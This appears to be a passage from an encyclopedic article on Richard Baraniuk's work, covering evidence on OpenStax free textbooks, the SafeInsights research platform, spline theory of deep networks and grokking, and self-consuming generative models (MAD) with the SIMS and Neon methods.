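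The scale of this work helps explain Baraniuk's education prizes. He won the McGraw Prize, which Kurp reports is for people "making a difference in the lives of students". The prize honours a former head of McGraw-Hill, a competitor of OpenStax. The IEEE has also given Baraniuk its James H. Mulligan, Jr. Education Medal.

### Do students learn more?

In one of the largest comparisons, Colvard and colleagues studied eight introductory courses at the University of Georgia that had switched to OpenStax books. They compared 11,681 students from before the switch with 10,141 from after it, with the same instructors in both groups. The average grade rose from 2.81 to 3.05 on a four-point scale. Students with Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, gained 0.32 points, and the others gained 0.21. One would expect a larger gain for Pell students if the free books mostly helped people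 who could not afford the old ones.

However, part-time students, whose grades were much lower, made up 16% of the earlier group and only 5% of the later one. Among full-time students the average grade rose by just 0.09, and withdrawals more than doubled, from 173 to 405. If the part-time share had stayed at 16%, the overall gain would have been about 0.17 instead of 0.24. Colvard and colleagues add that the university's teaching centre helped with some of the switches and changing the book probably led instructors to think harder about their teaching.

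Most comparisons are much smaller and find no difference. Grimaldi and colleagues, all at OpenStax when they wrote, argued that this is what one should expect even if free books work. Their "access hypothesis" is that a free textbook helps only the students who would otherwise not have had one. Suppose 10% of a class lacked the book and each of them gains 0.3 standard deviations from having it. The class average then rises by

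$$0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.03$$

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a study would need roughly 35,000 students, split evenly between the free book and the commercial one.

The researchers simulated such studies. They generated grades with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, took 5 points off every student without a book in the commercial-textbook group, and applied the usual statistical test. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. With 10,000 students, the test detected the benefit 89.3% of the time if 70% of students already had the book, but only 19% if 90% did.

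Grimaldi and colleagues then applied the simulation to 42 published comparisons. If the benefit were real, about 18 of these should have favoured the free books at an access rate of 40%, and about 5 at 80%. Nine did, which is within that range. But another 5 favoured the commercial books, when chance alone would produce about one. The access hypothesis does not predict that, so some of these studies probably reflected differences between classes or teachers. They mention a later analysis that attributed two of the negative results to confounding.

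By the same arithmetic, the Georgia result looks too large. Grades rose by 0.24 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, across the whole class. If having the book raises a student's grade by 0.25 standard deviations, as the simulations assume, more than 80% of the students would have had to lack it before the switch. Either having the book helps far more than that, or something else raised the grades.

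Nobody really knows how much having a textbook affects learning. Grimaldi and colleagues found no experiment that had measured it, so they assumed an effect size of 0.25, a conventional threshold for an educational effect that matters. Some of the evidence they cite is discouraging. In one survey, students who never read their textbook had grades as good as those of regular readers. The researchers, who work for a textbook publisher, were fairly candid in concluding that the question "remains unanswered". The third premise, which links cheaper books to better education, therefore has the weakest support.

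Some researchers on open education were equally unhappy with the evidence. *Open educational resources* (2020), by a researcher who had co-written some of the earlier studies, called many of them "woefully undertheorized". Those studies compared one copyright licence with another, but a licence has no obvious way to affect learning, whereas the price of a book does.

Later work has tried to compare more similar students. Faith and Breaux, in *Open Educational Resources and Educational Outcomes at a Community College*, used statistical matching to study pass and withdrawal rates at a Maryland college, and still described the existing research as mixed. OpenStax now says that students generally learn as well from open materials as from commercial ones, with the largest gains among students who face the highest barriers. It also points to Spring, a school district near Houston, where the Algebra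 1 pass rate rose 16 points in 2026 after the district adopted its book, the largest rise among the big Houston districts. But the effect of the book can't be separated from that of other changes in the district using its results alone.

### SafeInsights

If the effects are small and confined to some students, researchers need very large samples. In *This $90M Education Research Project Is Banking on Data Privacy* (Tamez-Robledo, 2024), Baraniuk complained that too many studies across education research use about 50 college students from a psychology class. Learning websites and apps have records on millions of students but cannot simply share those records with researchers.

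SafeInsights is meant to solve this problem. The NSF awarded OpenStax $90 million over five years to build it, the largest research award in Rice's history, according to Rice University's *Rice’s OpenStax awarded $90M to lead first-of-its-kind NSF research hub*. Researchers send their code to the data, which stay where they are. A researcher first proposes a study and writes the analysis using simulated records with the same structure as the real ones. The platform that holds the real records reviews the code and runs it inside a secure enclave, a closed computing environment. Staff check the output before releasing it. Researchers receive only totals and averages, typically for groups of at least 10 to 20 observations. SafeInsights' *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates two to four months for the whole process.

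One weakness of SafeInsights is its promise to let data partners control which studies run and which results are released. This control probably persuades platforms to join, but it could also let a company withhold a finding that its product does not work.

The system was still unfinished in mid-2026. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, described it as "currently under development" and tested their approach on a public dataset instead. They used 390,509 answers from 4,743 school students to compare programs that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and wrote the analysis so that they could later submit it to an enclave. According to its FAQ in December 2025, the first version of SafeInsights handles only existing data and cannot yet run experiments or combine platforms. It therefore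 could not run the experiment that Grimaldi and colleagues found missing, in which students are randomly assigned to have a textbook or go without.

### AI and the textbook

OpenStax has also let AI companies use its library. An August 2024 agreement with Google made more than 70 OpenStax textbooks searchable in the Gemini chatbot for adult users in the United States, and in June 2025 OpenStax agreed to supply material for Microsoft's Learning Zone, Rice University announced. Baraniuk presents these deals as continuing the original aim. "Access is evolving, and so are we," he said in Rice's October 2025 announcement, adding that he wanted students to find the books whether they came through a teacher, a search engine or an AI tool.

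Some people in open education are uncomfortable with this. The Floe Project's *Copyright, licensing, and Open Source AI* singles out the Google partnership when discussing educators' unease about commercial AI, including the worry that companies profit at the expense of a knowledge commons. OpenStax's current licence partly addresses this worry by requiring commercial users to get permission, but OpenStax chose to cooperate in these partnerships.

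The evidence that AI improves on the plain textbook is thin so far. Google built an experimental tool, Learn Your Way, on OpenStax content. In Google's own early evaluation, the tool's users scored 11 points higher than readers of an ordinary digital text on a test given weeks later. In a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, students seldom used it. Grimaldi and colleagues warned of the same problem with free textbooks, since students gain nothing from a book they don't read.

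Baraniuk's research in this area, much of it with Shashank Sonkar and Naiming Liu, includes work on language models that reproduce students' misconceptions. A tutor has to recognize faulty reasoning to correct it, but a model trained to reproduce mistakes may start making them itself. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) calls this a "regressive side effect" of training models for personalized learning.

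*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem and reports that models trained on a single misconception applied it too widely and became worse at solving problems correctly. For example, a model taught to add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators might do the same in problems where no student would make that mistake. Models trained on ten misconceptions at once learned to reproduce each of them and still solved problems as well as before. If these results hold up, it is easier to build an AI tutor trained on many kinds of mistakes than a model that convincingly imitates one confused student.

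## Deep-network theory and generative models trained on their own output

Engineers still develop deep networks, including the language models behind AI tutors, largely by trial and error. Since 2018, Baraniuk and his former doctoral student Randall Balestriero have worked to describe mathematically what a trained network computes. The US Navy's research office has supported this work through a university project on the foundations of deep learning. Baraniuk's group has also studied what happens when generative models train on the output of earlier ones.

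### Networks as splines

Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two of them are enough to make a bent line:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1).$$

When x is below 0, both units output zero, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and f(x) = x. Above 1, both are active, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is flat, then climbs to a peak at x = 1 and falls. Mathematicians call a continuous function made of straight pieces like these an affine spline.

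With more inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Together the boundaries cut the input space into regions. Within a region ω, every unit stays either on or off, so the whole network reduces to a matrix and a constant:

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + c_\omega .$$

Boundaries from later layers fold where they cross earlier ones, so a deep network can form complicated shapes. Guido Montúfar and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that deep networks can make more regions than shallow ones.

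The formula is exact for ReLU networks. Training moves a network's boundaries to fit the data, whereas wavelets sit on a fixed grid of positions and scales. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the theory covers only parts of them.

### What the regions explain

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) surveys what follows from this picture. One result concerns skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Engineers knew that networks with skip connections (ResNets) train more reliably, but not why. If training minimizes squared error, the error as a function of a layer's weights is made up of pieces of quadratic bowls. Training moves downhill on this surface, which works much better in a round bowl than in a long, narrow one. Rudolf Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that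 skip connections limit how stretched the bowls can get, while plain convolutional networks have no such limit.

The same geometry helps explain batch normalization, a common step that recentres and rescales each unit's input using the current batch of training data. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that it moves the region boundaries towards the data even before training begins. This gives the network more pieces near the data it has to fit.

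In an image generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, each region's matrix stretches or shrinks that region. If a region triples in volume, its images are spread three times as thinly. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk corrected for this by drawing more samples from the stretched regions. With this correction, a face generator whose training photographs included many dark-haired women produced 41% more male faces without retraining. The method assumes that the generator has already learned the range of real faces well.

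### Robustness that arrives late

The best-known experiment based on the spline picture is about grokking, in which a network acquires a useful property long after it has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk tested networks throughout training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, began to resist adversarial examples only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on the altered photographs as on ordinary ones.

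The group then counted how many region boundaries crossed a small neighbourhood around each data point. Typically the count fell, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered where the network switches from one answer to another. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration. It left the data points in large regions with gentle slopes, where a small change to the input has little effect on the output.

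Batch normalization provided a check because it pulls boundaries towards the data, which should hinder region migration. In the experiments that used it, robustness either never appeared or appeared much later.

### Description and prediction

The spline formula describes a trained network exactly, but it does not predict which regions training will produce. Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why the migration comes so late. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), developing a theory of how regions move during training is a major unsolved problem, even for shallow networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) adds that the boundary count needs tuning for each type of network, and that it can detect grokking but does not explain the delay.

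The number of regions alone is also a poor measure of a function's complexity. For example, a function whose slopes are 1, 1.01 and 1 has three pieces but is almost a straight line. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets of increasing width on photographs, 20% of which had noisy labels. Beyond a certain size, wider networks made fewer test errors and computed functions that were closer to linear, yet their regions kept getting denser. They compared networks of different sizes, so their results do not refute what Humayun and colleagues saw inside single networks over time.

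Later work has moved partway from description to prediction. In *GrokAlign* (2025), Walker, Humayun and colleagues, including Baraniuk, studied networks that minimize their training error while the size of A_ω stays bounded. They proved that if the constant c_ω is zero at the training points, every row of A_ω at a training point becomes a multiple of that point. Among matrices of this simple kind, that arrangement resists small disturbances best. They therefore added a penalty on the size of A_ω during training, and their networks grokked much sooner than with the usual penalty on the weights. The proof relies on strong assumptions, and researchers already knew that such penalties improve robustness.

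Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), an independent group at Cambridge and Oxford, propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations cause the migration. These are a handful of values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. Under certain conditions, one of them is enough to move a data point far from every boundary. The researchers tested this on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Setting its four largest values to zero raised the boundary count from 11.65 to 43.09, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random values changed little. But removing the largest values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the lost stability may come from general damage to the model.

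### Model Autophagy Disorder

Anyone who trains an image generator on pictures from the web now also trains it on pictures that other generators made. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contains some. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied what happens when this repeats for several generations in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), first posted in 2023. The Rice group named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from cattle.

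| Loop | Training data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Quality or diversity falls |
| Synthetic augmentation | Synthetic images plus a fixed set of real ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Synthetic images plus new real ones each time | No continuing decline if enough of the data is real |

The main experiments used StyleGAN2, trained on 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection, and a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The group measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. It also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the sets of generated and real images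 as a whole. A lower FID is better.

In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. The digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

Those runs sampled the models without favouring any images. In practice, people favour good-looking images, either by picking the best ones or by using a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical output. When the group did this, the digits stayed legible but grew less varied, until the model produced little more than one version of each.

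A bell curve shows how fast variety can disappear. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model, and the sampling keeps 90% of the variance each time. After ten generations,

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

so about 35% of the variance is left. After 44 generations it is less than 1%.

The group also proved that the variance eventually vanishes even without any such preference. Every finite sample gives a slightly wrong estimate of the variance, and these errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by 50% and the next underestimates it by 50%, the variance ends up at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. Larger samples reduce the errors and slow the loss.

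Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a similar decline in 2023, calling it "model collapse". According to Alemohammad and colleagues, Shumailov's group studied simpler generators as well as language models, but did not include a preference for quality. Shumailov's group also fine-tuned its language models in each generation instead of training them from scratch. The Rice study added the effect of that preference and the fresh-data loop.

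### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main reply to both groups is that developers keep their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the damage stays bounded if each generation's synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues accept this result but point out that performance levels off below the first model's.

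Estimating an average shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose every generation draws the same number of samples around the previous estimate, with the same spread. If it discards the older samples, each generation adds an equal amount of error variance, and after ten generations the total is ten times the first. If it keeps them, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool and adds only a hundredth as much. The total is then

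$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 1.55,$$

and it never reaches 1.65, however many generations follow.

The Rice group had already tried something close to this. Its StyleGAN2 experiment kept all the real faces and added 70,000 synthetic ones from each earlier model, and both quality and diversity still fell. With digits, pooling all the earlier synthetic images only slowed the decline. But these runs lasted at most ten generations, too few to tell a slow decline from one that is about to level off. The results are compatible, since a model can get worse in every generation and still approach a limit. Such a model would meet the group's definition of MAD, which requires only that the distance from real data keeps growing. But the paper's claim that future models are "doomed" without enough fresh real data seems too strong if the loss levels off at a tolerable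 level.

The MAD study also found that a moderate amount of synthetic data helped in the fresh-data loop, because it carried information from real data that earlier models had seen. Performance in this loop settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling preference, but not on the first model. In simulations with bell curves, synthetic data became harmful above a certain amount, and a stronger preference for quality lowered that amount. With no such preference, synthetic data always seemed to help. The safe amount stopped growing as real data became plentiful, so developers with little real data have the most to gain.

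### Using the damage to improve a model

If training on its own output makes a model worse, moving it in the opposite direction might make it better. The Rice group's first method based on this idea, SIMS, works on diffusion models. At each step of making an image, such a model computes a direction, called the score, that leads from noise towards more probable images. SIMS fine-tunes a copy of the model on the model's own output, computes both scores and steers away from the copy's:

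$$s = (1+\omega)\,s_r - \omega\,s_s ,$$

where s_r is the original model's score, s_s is the copy's and ω sets the strength. Tero Karras and colleagues proposed a related method the same year, steering away from a weaker model.

The group tested SIMS on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1.5 million synthetic images worsened a model's FID from 2.56 to 6.07. With the same synthetic images, SIMS improved it to 1.73. Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the procedure for 100 generations and found settings of ω at which quality did not decline. The drawback is that SIMS must run two models to make each image.

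Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, removed this cost by applying the idea to the model's weights. They briefly fine-tune a model with weights θ_r on its own images, which gives worse weights θ_s, and then compute

$$\theta = (1+w)\,\theta_r - w\,\theta_s ,$$

where w is a positive number. Suppose one weight is 2.0 and fine-tuning lowers it to 1.8. With w = 0.5, Neon sets it to 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.1. The result is a single model that runs like the original.

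Neon improved the FID of xAR-L, a strong ImageNet generator, from 1.28 to 1.02, a record at the time, using 0.36% more training compute. It also worked on several other kinds of image generator, sometimes with only 1,000 synthetic images. It needs no new real images for training, but the researchers chose w by comparing FID scores, which require real images to calculate.

Neon works because most generators favour typical images when they sample. Fine-tuning on those images makes the model favour them even more, and reversing the change brings back rarer kinds. In the tests, recall rose and precision fell somewhat. When sampling favours rare images instead, ordinary self-training would help and Neon would make the model worse. This happens, for instance, in generators that build an image piece by piece when their "temperature", a setting for randomness, is above 1, but such settings are uncommon.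 The mathematical guarantee also requires the original model to be fairly good, and too large a w pushes the model too far.

The group's latest method deliberately makes synthetic images worse so that there is a clearer mistake to reverse. *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs* (Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk, posted in September 2026) describes a generator around each random input as a matrix and a constant, much as the spline theory does. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and training on synthetic images concentrates the stretching in fewer directions. The new method exaggerates this concentration by shifting a fraction α of the squared stretching from the weaker directions to the strongest. If two directions have stretch factors of 4 and 3 and α is 0.2, their squares change from 16 and 9 to 17.8 and 7.2.

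Both Neon and SIMS worked better with these modified images than with ordinary output. In a test with Neon, random noise of the same strength was less effective, so the benefit seems to come from the geometry. The experiments cover only generators that make an image in one step, and the best α varied from about 0.05 for one model to 0.2 for another.

### Warnings about a polluted internet

Baraniuk's warnings about generative AI concern the data it produces. The MAD paper, which he co-wrote, describes a "doomsday scenario" in which uncontrolled MAD "could poison the entire Internet's data quality and diversity." It also predicts that there will soon be far more synthetic data than real data online. A year later, he and his SIMS co-authors wrote that synthetic data could be "both useful and safe" for training diffusion models. They presented this as a correction to earlier advice, including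 their own, to avoid synthetic data.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the correction, at least for images. Neon set its record with synthetic data. In *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), an independent group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, attached a small extra output to the middle of a finished image generator. This output produces a rough version of the picture, and the method steers the final picture away from it. The extra output worked better when trained on the generator's own images than on real photographs. On one strong model, the method improved the FID from 1.86 to 1.67.

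These methods do not remove the danger to the web, because they rely on developers generating the synthetic images themselves and knowing which ones they are. Someone who collects pictures or text from the internet often cannot tell which are synthetic, and so cannot steer a model away from them. The results also come from image benchmarks, so they cannot show whether synthetic text in training data has harmed the leading chatbots. Alemohammad and colleagues suggested detecting synthetic data or marking it with hidden watermarks. But they warned that self-consuming loops might amplify a watermark, which is itself an artefact, just as they amplified the cross-hatching on the faces.
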